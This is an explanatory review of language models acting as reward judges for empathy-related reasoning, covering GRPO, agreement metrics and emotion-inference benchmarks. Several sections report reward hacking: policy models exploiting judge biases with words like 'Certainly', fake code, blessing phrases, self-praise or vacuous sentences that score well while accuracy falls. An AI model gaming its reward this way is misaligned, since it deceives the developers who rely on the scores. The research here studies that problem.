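# Language models as reward judges of empathy-related reasoning

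## Empathy-related reasoning, reward judges and the measures used to test them

Empathy-related reasoning is written inference about what has happened to another person, what they feel and why, and what kind of support would suit them. Some language models write out such reasoning before they reply to someone in distress. Developers can try to improve it with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. People cannot read every output of a training run, so a second language model, called a reward judge, often evaluates them, and its verdict becomes a numerical score. A reward judge is useful only if it detects errors in the reasoning.

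A small invented case shows what that involves. A seeker, the person who describes a difficulty, writes: "My best friend forgot my birthday yesterday. It's fine." The supporter, here a model, writes three reasoning steps before it replies:

1. The seeker's best friend missed their birthday, and the seeker chose to bring it up.
2. The seeker feels neutral about it, since they say it is fine.
3. The seeker has said little so far, so an open question about the day fits better than advice.

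The reply then asks how the seeker ended up spending the day. If the seeker was in fact hurt, the second step, on emotion, is wrong, but the other two are still correct and the reply is still decent. The division into situation, emotion and strategy follows Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *COMPEER*, who trained a support model with a reward for each step.

### How a score becomes training

The model being trained is called the policy model. When a language model scores its outputs, it gives the verdict as text, which developers have to convert to a number, such as +1 for "correct" and −1 for "wrong", or a rating on a scale. The scorer may be a general judge, which is an existing model given a prompt but no special training for the task, or a trained reward model, which developers have fine-tuned on human labels or preferences. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026)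 uses general judges. Each judge reads the prompt, the response and a rubric of weighted criteria, then gives a single rating, which the training code rescales.

The choice of judge matters a good deal. Liu and colleagues trained the same small model with five different judges and kept the rubrics fixed. On HealthBench, a test of health conversations, the trained models scored between 0.296 and 0.339, compared with 0.257 for the untrained model. A language model also graded that test, so some of the spread could reflect preferences the grader shares with the judges. But scores also varied on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions with known answers, from 0.345 to 0.406. Training with several of the judges also led to longer answers. With one of them, 97% of responses reached a 4,000-character cap after training, compared with about 4% before.

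An outcome reward is one score for the final reply or answer. In the birthday case it would probably be positive, because a question about the day suits a hurt person as well as an indifferent one. Training would then strengthen the mistaken second step along with the rest of the output. A process reward scores each step separately, here +1, −1 and +1.

Mathematics has the same difficulty. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, note that models trained on outcomes regularly reach the right answer by incorrect reasoning. They had people label the steps of model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and trained a reward model on 800,000 of these labels. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, this model picked a correct solution out of 100 candidates 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers.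 They used the reward models only to select among finished solutions, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when a policy model is trained against the step scores.

*VeriGate* (2026), a paper on combining both kinds of reward, points out that process reward models are themselves learned and can be biased or badly calibrated. A policy model may then learn to produce outputs that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that if steps are rewarded for merely looking plausible, the policy model may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. This is a real concern for empathy-related reasoning because models can easily produce fluent sentences about feelings.

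Both Wang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. The policy model writes a group of *G* outputs to the same prompt, and the judge gives each one a reward. The method then converts each reward *r<sub>i</sub>* into an advantage *A<sub>i</sub>*, which measures how far the output stands above or below its group:

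$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

"Std" is the standard deviation, the typical distance of the rewards from their mean. Suppose there are four outputs for the birthday message, and each reward is the sum of the three step scores. One output has every step right and gets a reward of 3. Two outputs, including the one above, have one wrong step and get 1 each. The last has two wrong steps and gets −1. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 1.41, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The update raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in the first output and lowers it in the last. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can gain from changing those probabilities, and many versions add a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. Because each advantage is relative to the rewards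 of the whole group, a judge's mistake about one output can shift the advantages of the others.

*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version for process rewards. It normalizes each step's score against all the step scores in the group, then sets each token's advantage to the sum of the normalized scores for its own step and every later one. In the birthday case, the penalty for the second step therefore applies to the tokens of the first two steps but not the third.

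### Why emotional support has no answer checker

Outcome rewards in mathematics and programming often need no judge. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes a model that puts its final answer in a box, where a rule can check it, and writes programs that a compiler runs against test cases. DeepSeek did not use neural reward models, for outcomes or for steps, on these tasks because it had observed that they were open to reward hacking in large-scale training. It had no such rule for general requests, so it trained one reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses to score helpfulness and another on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. It used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final training stage, because it had found that longer exposure may lead to reward hacking.

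Emotional support belongs with the general requests. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, separates verifiable tasks from those without a ground-truth answer that a machine could check, such as commonsense reasoning and ethical deliberation. Rules and test cases cannot determine whether the seeker is hurt or whether a reply misreads them. A program can confirm that all three reasoning steps are present, but not whether the second is mistaken. A rubric breaks the evaluation into smaller questions, but a judge still has to answer each one.

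Automatic checkers in mathematics are limited too, since they usually check only the final answer. Lightman and colleagues found no simple way to automate the checking of steps and relied on human labellers. Support conversations have no automatic check for either the final response or the reasoning steps.

### What "correct" can mean

Whether the second step is wrong depends on which of three standards is applied: consistency with the conversation, agreement with what the seeker reports feeling, or agreement with what trained observers infer. These standards can give different results even for a two-sentence message. "The seeker feels neutral" is consistent with a literal reading of the conversation, because the seeker wrote "it's fine", but it doesn't match the seeker's own report. Trained observers might accept or reject it.

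People's labels for their own emotions sometimes differ from the labels outside annotators give. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), a study of customer service conversations, participants labelled the emotions in their own messages, and outside annotators then labelled the same messages. The messages that participants marked as annoyed had an 11.7% overlap with those that annotators marked as neutral.

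Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, measured the gap more broadly. They asked 123 social media users to label 729 of their own posts with 27 emotions or "neutral", then had strangers and five language models label the same posts. Agreement with the users' own labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion. The models agreed with the users more than the strangers did on most emotions. The exceptions were grief, sadness and curiosity, where strangers of the user's own age group, gender and race did as well as the models or better. Newer models may well improve on these figures, but they can't recover what a user felt if it isn't in the text, and some of it may not be.

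Self-report is also an imperfect standard. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared experts' and crowdworkers' ratings of supportive replies with the seekers' own ratings of how understood or cared for those replies made them feel. On the same kind of scale, median agreement with the seekers was only 0.11 for trained experts and 0.33 for untrained crowdworkers. Kumar and colleagues suspect that seekers and crowdworkers both inflate their ratings out of politeness. If so, the crowdworkers' higher agreement reflects a shared bias more than insight.

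The three steps of the birthday example need different standards. The first can be checked against the transcript, and the seeker is the best authority on the second. The third, whether a question fits better than advice, doesn't depend on a private fact, and the judgment of trained observers is probably the best standard available. Most data sets of this kind contain only observers' labels. A high score on them shows that a judge agrees with observers, which is useful to know but doesn't establish that the judge is right about the seeker.

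Psychology offers a more detailed account of what the second step should contain. Appraisal theory holds that emotions arise from how a person evaluates, or appraises, an event, and not from the event alone. In *Appraisal theories of emotion*, Moors, Ellsworth and colleagues list the evaluations that most versions of the theory share: whether the event matters to the person's goals, whether it helps or hinders them, how certain it is, who or what caused it, and how far the person can control or cope with it. The same event can therefore produce different emotions. A seeker who blames the friend and finds the lapse unfair is likely to be angry. One who sees the friendship fading and feels unable to stop it is more likely to be sad, and one who never cared about birthdays may feel very little. Survey evidence in *Intensity and Duration of Negative Emotions* fits the first two cases. People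 rated episodes of anger among the highest for injustice and for other people's responsibility, and episodes of sadness lowest for their ability to cope with the feeling. A meta-analysis of 309 studies, *Associations between cognitive appraisals and emotions* (2024), found statistically significant support for 75% of the links that earlier work had predicted, with a mean correlation of 0.33. A correlation of that size is respectable for psychology, but it means that an appraisal makes an emotion more likely and does not determine it.

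Appraisal theory is useful to a judge because it gives the reasoning intermediate parts to check. For example, "The seeker is hurt because a close friend overlooked something that mattered to them" contains several claims that someone could dispute, compared with one in "The seeker is sad." Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026) built a test on this idea in *CAREBench*. They asked people to describe a real event, explain in writing how they saw it, rate it on 22 appraisal items and name their emotions. Observers did the same from the description alone.

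Support strategies for the third step often come from the helping skills theory of the counselling psychologist Clara Hill. Wang and colleagues derive eight strategies from it, including progressive questioning.

### Measuring a judge

Suppose people have marked eight of ten reasoning steps as correct and two as wrong. Judge A accepts all ten. Judge B rejects two, one that people marked wrong and one they marked correct.

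| Measure | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Wrong-step recall | 0% | 50% |
| False rejection rate | 0% | 12.5% |
| Weighted F1 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.38 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | −0.06 | 0.41 |

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the human labels. The two judges have the same accuracy, even though Judge A marks every step correct without assessing it. As a source of reward, Judge A would give the birthday reasoning full marks despite its mistaken second step. Its accuracy rises with the share of steps that are correct, and would reach 95% if only one step in twenty were wrong.

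Recall is the share of cases in a class that the judge correctly identifies. Wrong-step recall is the share of the steps people marked wrong that the judge also marks wrong, and it makes Judge A's failure obvious. It should be reported with the false rejection rate, which is the share of correct steps that the judge marks wrong, because a judge that rejected every step would have perfect wrong-step recall.

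F1 combines recall and precision (the share of the judge's verdicts for a class that are right) into one score that is high only when both are high. Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores for each class in proportion to class size. Judge A has an F1 of 0.89 on correct steps and 0 on wrong ones, but correct steps carry four fifths of the weight, so its weighted F1 is still a respectable 0.71.

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce. Judge A always says "correct", which would match 80% of these labels by chance, so its kappa is 0. Judge B also agrees with 80% of the labels, but it says "correct" only 80% of the time, so chance would produce 68% agreement. Its agreement is 12 points above chance out of a possible 32, which gives a kappa of 0.38. Krippendorff's alpha compares observed disagreement with the disagreement that chance would produce, and it can handle more than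 two raters and missing ratings.

Many studies ask for ratings on a scale instead of a yes or no. For these ratings, weighted kappa penalizes small disagreements less than large ones. In the common quadratic form, a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies, rather than from differences between raters or noise. It has several forms, which can give different values for the same ratings. If one rater gives three replies 1, 2 and 3 and another gives them 2, 3 and 4, the form that measures only consistency is 1, while the form that requires the same numbers is 0.67.

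Kumar and colleagues show that F1 on a rating scale can depend heavily on where the analyst cuts the scale into two classes. On one seven-point item, about how accepted a reply would make the seeker feel, the F1 between an expert and crowdworkers ranged from 45 to 94.7 out of 100 for the same ratings, depending on the cut. They prefer weighted kappa, which they compare with how closely trained experts agree with one another on the same item. The median kappa between experts was 0.58, but individual pairs ranged from 0.11 to 0.84 across the items. A judge that scores 0.5 therefore has little room for improvement on an item where experts also reach 0.5, but falls clearly short where they reach 0.8.

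## How a judge's errors change the reward

A judge's wrong-step recall and false rejection rate together determine how much more a correct step earns than a wrong one. Call the recall *r* and the false rejection rate *f*, and suppose an accepted step earns +1 and a rejected one −1. The judge accepts a correct step with probability 1 − *f* and rejects it with probability *f*, so a correct step earns 1 − 2*f* on average. By the same reasoning, a wrong step earns 1 − 2*r*. The difference is

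$$(1 - 2f) - (1 - 2r) = 2(r - f)$$

A perfect judge, with *r* = 1 and *f* = 0, gives a difference of 2. A judge that accepts every step or decides by coin toss gives a difference of 0.

On the emotion step, Wang and colleagues measured a recall of 4.26% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, a general judge from 2024, and 36.04% for UnifiReward-P, a reward model they trained. If the judges never reject a correct step, GPT-4o's difference reaches its maximum of 0.085, about 4% of the ideal, and UnifiReward-P's reaches its maximum of 0.72. If each judge rejected 5% of correct steps, GPT-4o's difference would be −0.015, so the reward would slightly favour wrong steps, while UnifiReward-P's would still be 0.62.

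Even when the difference is positive, most of the penalties can fall on correct steps. Suppose a fifth of the emotion steps are wrong and GPT-4o rejects 2% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 steps, it would reject about 9 of the 200 wrong ones and 16 of the 800 correct ones, so nearly two thirds of its rejections would be mistakes. The average reward would still be higher for correct steps, but only by 0.045.

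### A group of four outputs

GRPO compares outputs within a group, so these averages affect the policy model through a few verdicts at a time. For example, four outputs for the birthday message might differ only in the emotion step, where three correctly describe the seeker as hurt and the fourth describes the seeker as neutral.

| Judge's verdicts | Advantage of each correct output | Advantage of the wrong output |
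|---|---|---|
| Accepts all four | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Rejects only the wrong one | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58 | −1.73 |
| Rejects only one correct one | +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 | +0.58 |

If the judge accepts all four outputs, every reward equals the mean and the group has no effect on training. If it rejects one, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, which gives the advantages in the other two rows. The rejected output gets an advantage of −1.73 whether or not the rejection was correct. In the last row, training makes one correct reading of the seeker less likely and the misreading more likely.

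Normalization also prevents a developer from softening mistakes by making the penalty smaller. If a rejected step earned 0.9 instead of −1, the standard deviation would shrink in proportion and the advantages would stay the same. A single rejection among *G* outputs always gets an advantage of −√(*G* − 1), which is −1.73 in a group of four and −2.65 in a group of eight. A lenient judge rarely rejects an output, so each rejection has a large effect on the output that receives it. Some variants of GRPO skip the division by the standard deviation. The advantages in the example are then +0.5 and −1.5 and depend on the size of the penalty, but a mistaken rejection still counts as much as a justified one.

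A lenient judge also leaves most groups without a signal. If each output independently has a one-in-five chance of containing a wrong emotion step, a perfect judge gives mixed verdicts in 59% of groups of four. A judge with GPT-4o's recall and no false rejections gives them in about 3%.

### Random errors

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the output is correct, not on the prompt or the wording. Random errors push different outputs in different directions, so over many samples they largely cancel and leave the average difference of 2(*r* − *f*). More samples can't make that difference larger. If *f* is greater than *r*, more samples only make training move more consistently in the wrong direction.

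Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this means for GRPO. Their theory uses Youden's index *J*, which is the share of correct outputs that the judge accepts minus the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. In the notation used here that is (1 − *f*) − (1 − *r*), or simply *r* − *f*. The gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong outputs is

$$\frac{J}{\sigma}$$

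where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. When *J* is positive, wrong outputs gradually disappear. At zero the policy model drifts, and below zero wrong outputs take over. Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by randomly corrupting the rewards of a small model that was learning to write Python programs, and its accuracy rose or fell as the sign of *J* predicted. In their theory, a small positive *J* makes learning slower but does not lower the final accuracy.

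El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, analyze training that includes the common penalty for drifting from a reference model. They find that random errors weaken the reward but not the penalty, so training settles at a lower accuracy however long it runs. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, point out that this is compatible with Rad and colleagues' finding of full recovery, which assumes no such penalty.

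Some models tolerate much more random error than others. In experiments that Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% under clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed. The direction of the errors also matters. In Rad and colleagues' programming task, with *J* fixed at 0.3, accuracy was 16.0% when most errors were rejections of correct programs and 14.6% when most were acceptances of wrong ones, compared with 20.8% under clean rewards. Judges with low wrong-step recall err mainly by accepting, the kind of error that lowered accuracy more in this task.

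*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes earlier findings that noisy data does little harm, arguing that the supposedly noisy training data in that work contained many correct labels. When the data really was noisy, even methods designed to stabilize training did no better than plain GRPO.

All of this evidence comes from mathematics and programming, and much of it from errors that researchers injected at random. A language model judging emotional support is unlikely to make random errors, because it will tend to give similar verdicts on similar sentences. Program tests don't fail at random either. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies tests that persistently accept wrong solutions to particular tasks.

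### Errors that training can exploit

A systematic error depends on some feature of the prompt or output, such as warmth, length or fluency. If a judge accepts wrong steps whenever they have a certain feature, more samples give the policy model more chances to find the feature and more reward for using it, rather than cancelling the error.

The judge's recall then falls during training, even though the judge hasn't changed. Suppose it catches 60% of wrong emotion steps written in plain language but none written in warm language. If 10% of the wrong steps are warm at the start, its recall is 54%. Once 90% are warm, its recall is 6%. Recall can also fall because the outputs become harder to judge. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which no model was trained against the judge, but the share of wrong outputs it rejected still fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them became stronger.

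Egashira and colleagues compared random and systematic errors by adding one kind at a time to a perfect checker. They used the checker to train models with groups of four outputs on sums such as "332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756". The results below are for Qwen3-1.7B, which scored 20.6% before training.

| Error added to the checker | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers, at random | 82.2% |
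| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% |

The last two errors differ only in the word, but the model behaved differently with each. It put "Certainly" in front of mostly sound working, while to use "python" it wrote imitation program code followed by an invented result. The checker's overall error rate at the start did not predict how much it would harm training. When Egashira and colleagues had the checker accept near misses on only one side of the right value, it made fewer mistakes at first but training ended worse.

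Length was harder to exploit. When the checker accepted wrong answers of a certain length, learning usually only slowed, although accuracy levelled off early if that length was close to what the model would normally write. Systematically rejecting correct answers also did less harm in most cases. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving. A judge of emotional support that rejected tentative wording might similarly teach a policy model to write "is hurt" instead of "may be hurt". A change of style does no harm in arithmetic, but this one would remove a useful expression of doubt.

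Rewarding individual steps doesn't prevent a model from exploiting a judge's errors. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a small model on competition mathematics using only the scores of process reward models. With one of them, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 4%. A model this small would struggle with these problems under any reward, so the low accuracy alone is weak evidence of exploitation. Tiwari and colleagues also rephrased the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics, and the average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained model's average was 0.246, so 43% of the gain had come from wording. Scores from a larger version of the same reward model had barely changed when they rephrased ordinary solutions, which suggests that a check before training could miss this weakness.

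With the other process reward model, the policy model ended up writing a single sentence that promised to solve the problem step by step, which earned full reward because it contained no error. An equivalent in empathy-related reasoning would be a sentence such as "The seeker has feelings about what happened", which is hard to mark wrong but doesn't help a supporter. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (*Linking Process to Outcome*, 2025) also observed process rewards that kept rising while accuracy in mathematics fell.

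The experiment closest to support conversations is by Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following tasks and health questions and gave the judge a known bias by adding a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature. On the health questions, the model began exploiting a bonus for "blessing phrases" at about step 68. It scored 43.2 on HealthBench after training, compared with 47.4 after training without the bonus and 42.8 before any training, so the bias removed nearly all the benefit. With a bonus for self-praise, exploitation began later, at about step 460, but the score fell to 36.1.

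The policy model exploited the bonus in six of eight settings. It found a feature sooner if good answers already tended to contain it early in training. Warmth is probably such a feature in emotional support, because good replies are often warm. If so, a policy model can easily exploit a judge that mistakes warmth for understanding, and the exploitation will look like progress at first.

Policy models don't learn to exploit every systematic error a judge makes. Gupta and Joshi describe a programming experiment in which incomplete tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points without affecting accuracy on new problems, and the wrong acceptances did not spread. They conclude that harm depends less on how often a judge errs than on whether the policy model can find and reproduce the error. The evidence is narrow, though, because 44 of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model used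 one from the Qwen family, and most tasks were mathematical. The mechanism should carry over to emotional support, but these experiments can't show how quickly it would take effect there or how severe the harm would be.

Using several judges helps less than one might expect because their errors overlap. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models gave about as much independent information as two.

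### Combining an unreliable score with others

Developers usually combine a step's score with others before GRPO compares the outputs, and adding the scores loses information about which part was wrong. Suppose an output gets five scores of +1 or −1, one for each of three reasoning steps, one for the quality of the reply and one for the format. The total is 3 if only the emotion step is wrong, and also 3 if only the reply is poor. GRPO treats such outputs identically, as *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

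A policy model can therefore make up for failing on one component by succeeding on others, a problem that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes for rubrics. An unreliable judge makes this worse. With GPT-4o's recall, reading the emotion correctly is worth at most 0.085 on average, while a good reply can be worth up to 2. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) proves that when a rule treats two rewards alike, training can settle on the one that is easier to earn. The proof assumes that earning one reward gives a higher combined reward than earning neither, which is true of a sum but not of a harmonic mean in which the missing reward counts as zero.

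*PERM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses three judge scores, which cover the supporter's understanding, how the reply expresses that understanding, and how the seeker would receive it. It combines them with the harmonic mean, which is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals, because a low score pulls this mean down sharply.

| Understanding, expression, reception | Ordinary mean | Harmonic mean |
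|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

If the score of 0.2 is accurate, the harmonic mean is the better choice because it ranks a pleasant reply based on a misreading below a mediocre reply based on a correct reading, while the ordinary mean ranks them equally. If the 0.2 is a mistake, the harmonic mean ranks an excellent output below a mediocre one. If the judge overlooks a misreading and gives 0.8, both means are 0.80, so the misreading doesn't lower the reward under either.

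In this example the harmonic mean doubles the effect of the understanding score, from 0.20 to 0.40, whether or not that score is right, and it does not improve *r* − *f*. When only that score varies within a group, GRPO's normalization cancels the doubling, so the choice of mean makes no difference. When the other scores vary too, the harmonic mean gives more influence to whichever score is lowest. If the judge rarely notices errors but sometimes rejects correct reasoning, this gives its mistakes more influence.

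*Beyond Correctness*, by Ye, Yu and colleagues, uses process scores only to select training examples in mathematics, instead of blending them with the reward for correct answers. It keeps correct answers with high process scores and wrong answers with low ones. This improved accuracy by more than 4% over methods that blend the two rewards. But the method needs an accurate check of the final answer, which emotional support does not have.

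## Whether models can make the inferences they are asked to check

A judge may accept a wrong emotion step because it can't infer what the seeker felt, or it may be able to infer this but still accept the step because it reads plausibly. Tests that ask models to make such inferences help tell these failures apart, but they are only indirect evidence about judging, because checking an inference can be easier than producing one. A judge doesn't need to know how the seeker in the birthday example felt to reject the claim that the friend remembered the date, since the message contradicts it. Checking a claim about an unstated feeling is harder, because the judge has little to compare it with except its own inference. The tests don't measure how much easier checking is, so nobody can convert their scores into wrong-step recall.

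### From situation to emotion in CAREBench

The most detailed of these tests is CAREBench, which Sun and colleagues built to follow the chain that appraisal theory describes, from situation to appraisal to emotion. It contains 1,000 first-person accounts of recent emotional events, each about 95 tokens long on average. The writers, who lived in the UK or the US, first answered five open questions about the event:

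- how much it mattered to them (relevance)
- whether things went as they expected (certainty)
- how it helped or hurt them (congruence)
- whether they felt in control (control)
- who or what was most responsible (accountability)

They rated 22 statements, such as "This situation is under my control", on a five-point scale. They then rated how positive and how negative they felt, and chose all the emotions that applied from ten positive and ten negative groups. For 500 of the accounts, five observers each read the account alone and answered the same questions as they thought the writer would.

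Sun and colleagues gave six models the same tasks, told them to imagine being the writer, and compared their answers with the writer's own. The two strongest models were GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Measure | Observers | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on the 22 appraisal ratings | 0.389 | 0.365 | 0.357 |
| Error on negative intensity | 0.324 | 0.251 | 0.237 |
| Error on positive intensity | 0.259 | 0.210 | 0.213 |
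| F1 on negative labels, averaged over accounts | 0.564 | 0.630 | 0.639 |
| F1 on positive labels, averaged over accounts | 0.615 | 0.556 | 0.490 |
| F1 on positive labels, pooled over all accounts | 0.525 | 0.517 | 0.535 |

Both models beat the average observer on the ratings and on negative emotions. This is encouraging for emotional support, where most emotions are negative, but the errors are still large. If the normalization divides by the width of the scale, as is usual, an error of 0.36 is about 1.4 points on a five-point scale.

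The models did worse than observers on positive labels when every account counted equally, but the gap nearly disappeared when the labels were pooled. The models were particularly weak on hope. When writers reported feeling hopeful, observers identified it in 60% of cases, Claude in 43% and GPT-5.2 in 32%. A judge with the same weakness might reject a correct inference that the writer of a sad message feels some hope.

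Among the appraisals, the models had the most difficulty with accountability, control and certainty. The error was 0.18 for both models and 0.22 for observers on the statement that the situation matters to the writer. On the statement that someone else is responsible, it was 0.39 for Claude, 0.45 for GPT-5.2 and 0.40 for observers. These appraisals are hard for people too, so the models are weak here mostly compared with their own performance elsewhere. This weakness still matters for a judge, because blame and control help to distinguish anger from sadness. In the birthday example, a judge could infer fairly reliably whether the seeker minds, but much less reliably whether they blame the friend.

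### The quality of the written reasoning

Ratings and labels can be scored automatically, but the answers to the five open questions are free text, so Sun and colleagues had two people evaluate the answers for 100 accounts. For each question, the evaluators saw the writer's answer, one from each model and one from an observer. They first decided whether each answer was consistent with the writer's. They accepted 57% of Claude's answers, 57% of GPT-5.2's and 45% of the observers'. Answers from the other four models were also accepted more often than the observers'.

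The evaluators then chose the single answer most consistent with the writer's. They picked the observer's answer 15.2% of the time, more often than Claude's (14.9%) or GPT-5.2's (12.1%).

Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to the style of the answers. Observers wrote briefly, and their answers were often the closest match when the situation was clear. The models wrote fuller answers, which were more likely to overlap with the writer's on at least one point. For example, one writer whose favourite team had lost said they had no control because they were only watching from home. The observer and Claude both gave this reason, but Claude added that the writer felt completely powerless and frustrated, and the evaluators preferred the observer's answer. In another account, a friend's elderly mother had died, and the writer said that this hadn't really helped or hurt them. The observer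 assumed that the death had hurt the writer, while Claude correctly inferred that it hadn't.

Neither comparison is strong evidence, because the evaluators often disagreed. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for any number of raters, was 0.25 for consistency and 0.10 for the best answer, so the narrow gap between the observers and Claude means very little. The evaluators often disagreed about whether an answer matched the writer's own explanation even though they could read that explanation, which a judge of support conversations normally can't do.

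### Adding reasoning to the input

Sun and colleagues also tested whether reasoning helps a model with the later parts of the chain. They gave each model the account and the writer's own answers to the five questions, then compared its predictions with those it made from the account alone. The error on the appraisal ratings fell for all six models, by 0.019 for Claude and 0.022 for GPT-5.2. Predictions of negative intensity also improved for all six. The effect on the emotion labels was less clear, because the models found more of the right emotions but also added wrong ones.

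They then replaced the writer's answers with the model's own answers, and most predictions got worse. The appraisal error rose by 0.017 for Claude and 0.011 for GPT-5.2, but fell for Llama 3.1-8B. GPT-5.2's F1 on negative labels dropped by 0.103, from 0.630 to about 0.53, below the observers' 0.564. Sun and colleagues noticed that the models tended to use overly emotional language in their reasoning, which is one likely cause of the worse predictions.

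This is a risk for any judge that writes out its interpretation of a seeker before giving a verdict, since an early overstatement could affect the rest of its assessment. The risk may extend to a judge that reads a policy model's reasoning, if that reasoning is similarly exaggerated. But it is probably smaller for judges than the experiment suggests. The prompt put the generated reasoning together with the writer's account, with little to indicate that the reasoning might be wrong. To a judge, the reasoning is clearly an inference that may be wrong, so the judge could discount it.

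### Right labels with wrong reasons

CAREBench gives several reasons to doubt that a developer can check only a model's emotion label and assume the reasoning behind it is correct. EmoLLaMa, a model trained on emotion data, wrote reasoning that overlapped most with the writers' own wording, but it had the lowest F1 on both positive and negative labels. PsyLLM, trained on synthetic counselling dialogues, had the lowest error on the appraisal ratings but did worse than GPT-5.2 and Claude on the labels.

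In another experiment, Sun and colleagues tested whether models use the reasoning they receive. They took cases where the writer and an observer had rated an appraisal on opposite sides of the midpoint, replaced the writer's reasoning in the input with the observer's, and checked whether the model's ratings moved in the same direction as the human ones. The ratings from GPT-5.2, Claude and Qwen 3.5-9B generally did, while EmoLLaMa's hardly changed. Llama 3.1-8B and PsyLLM responded more weakly than the top three, even though both had beaten the observers on negative labels. These two models may have learned which emotions usually go with which events without evaluating the event from the writer's point of view. That would work for typical cases but fail when a seeker sees an event in an unusual way.

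More recent models show a similar separation. In *From Surface to Depth*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) tested models on video clips and scored the emotion label and the appraisal reasoning separately. The reasoning score, out of 100, measures how similar a model's text is to a reference on six appraisal dimensions. The following models received images and a transcript but no sound.

| Model | Reasoning score | Label accuracy |
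|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56.3 | 46.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 49.5 | 57.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 48.7 | 46.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 48.3 | 51.6% |

GPT-5.2 had the best reasoning score of the four but was almost 11 points less accurate than Qwen3.8-Max. The reasoning score is a crude measure, however. A model drafted the references, which volunteers then checked and helped to revise, so the score may favour models with a similar style. An answer also gets zero for any dimension it leaves out, which penalizes brief answers as heavily as wrong ones. The two scores can rank models differently, but these results aren't good evidence about which model reasons best.

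*CoMMET* (2026) tests theory of mind, the ability to infer what other people believe, want or feel. In one example, Llama-4-Maverick answered the first question about a story correctly, but when asked to explain why a father had packed a particular cookie, it made up an instruction from the mother. Models can also pass some theory-of-mind tests by using shortcuts in the questions, which is another reason to be careful with correct answers.

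### Reasoning forward and backward

*Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (Yeo and Jaidka, 2025) controlled the appraisals directly instead of collecting them from people. Its stories are versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two people each choose whether to cooperate with or betray the other. In one, two contestants promise to split $10,000. If both keep the promise, they get half each. If only one steals, he takes everything, and if both steal, they get nothing. The other stories involve a business deal and a romantic relationship.

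For the forward task, Yeo and Jaidka varied what each person chose, whether the main character thought the outcome was fair, and whom he held responsible. They wrote each version in three phrasings, for a total of 432 stories. Each model had to choose the character's most likely emotion from six: anger, disappointment, joy, pride, regret and relief. Accuracy was 52.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, 54.0% for Mistral 7B, 55.6% for OpenAI's o3-mini and 57.9% for Gemma 7B. Random guessing would give about 17%.

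The models' ratings of emotional intensity depended clearly on the outcome and its fairness, but very little on responsibility. Appraisal theory predicts the most anger when a character cooperates, is betrayed and holds the other person responsible, but stating that the other person was responsible did not raise the anger ratings as expected. Gemma also gave high anger ratings whenever the character thought the outcome was unfair, whatever had happened.

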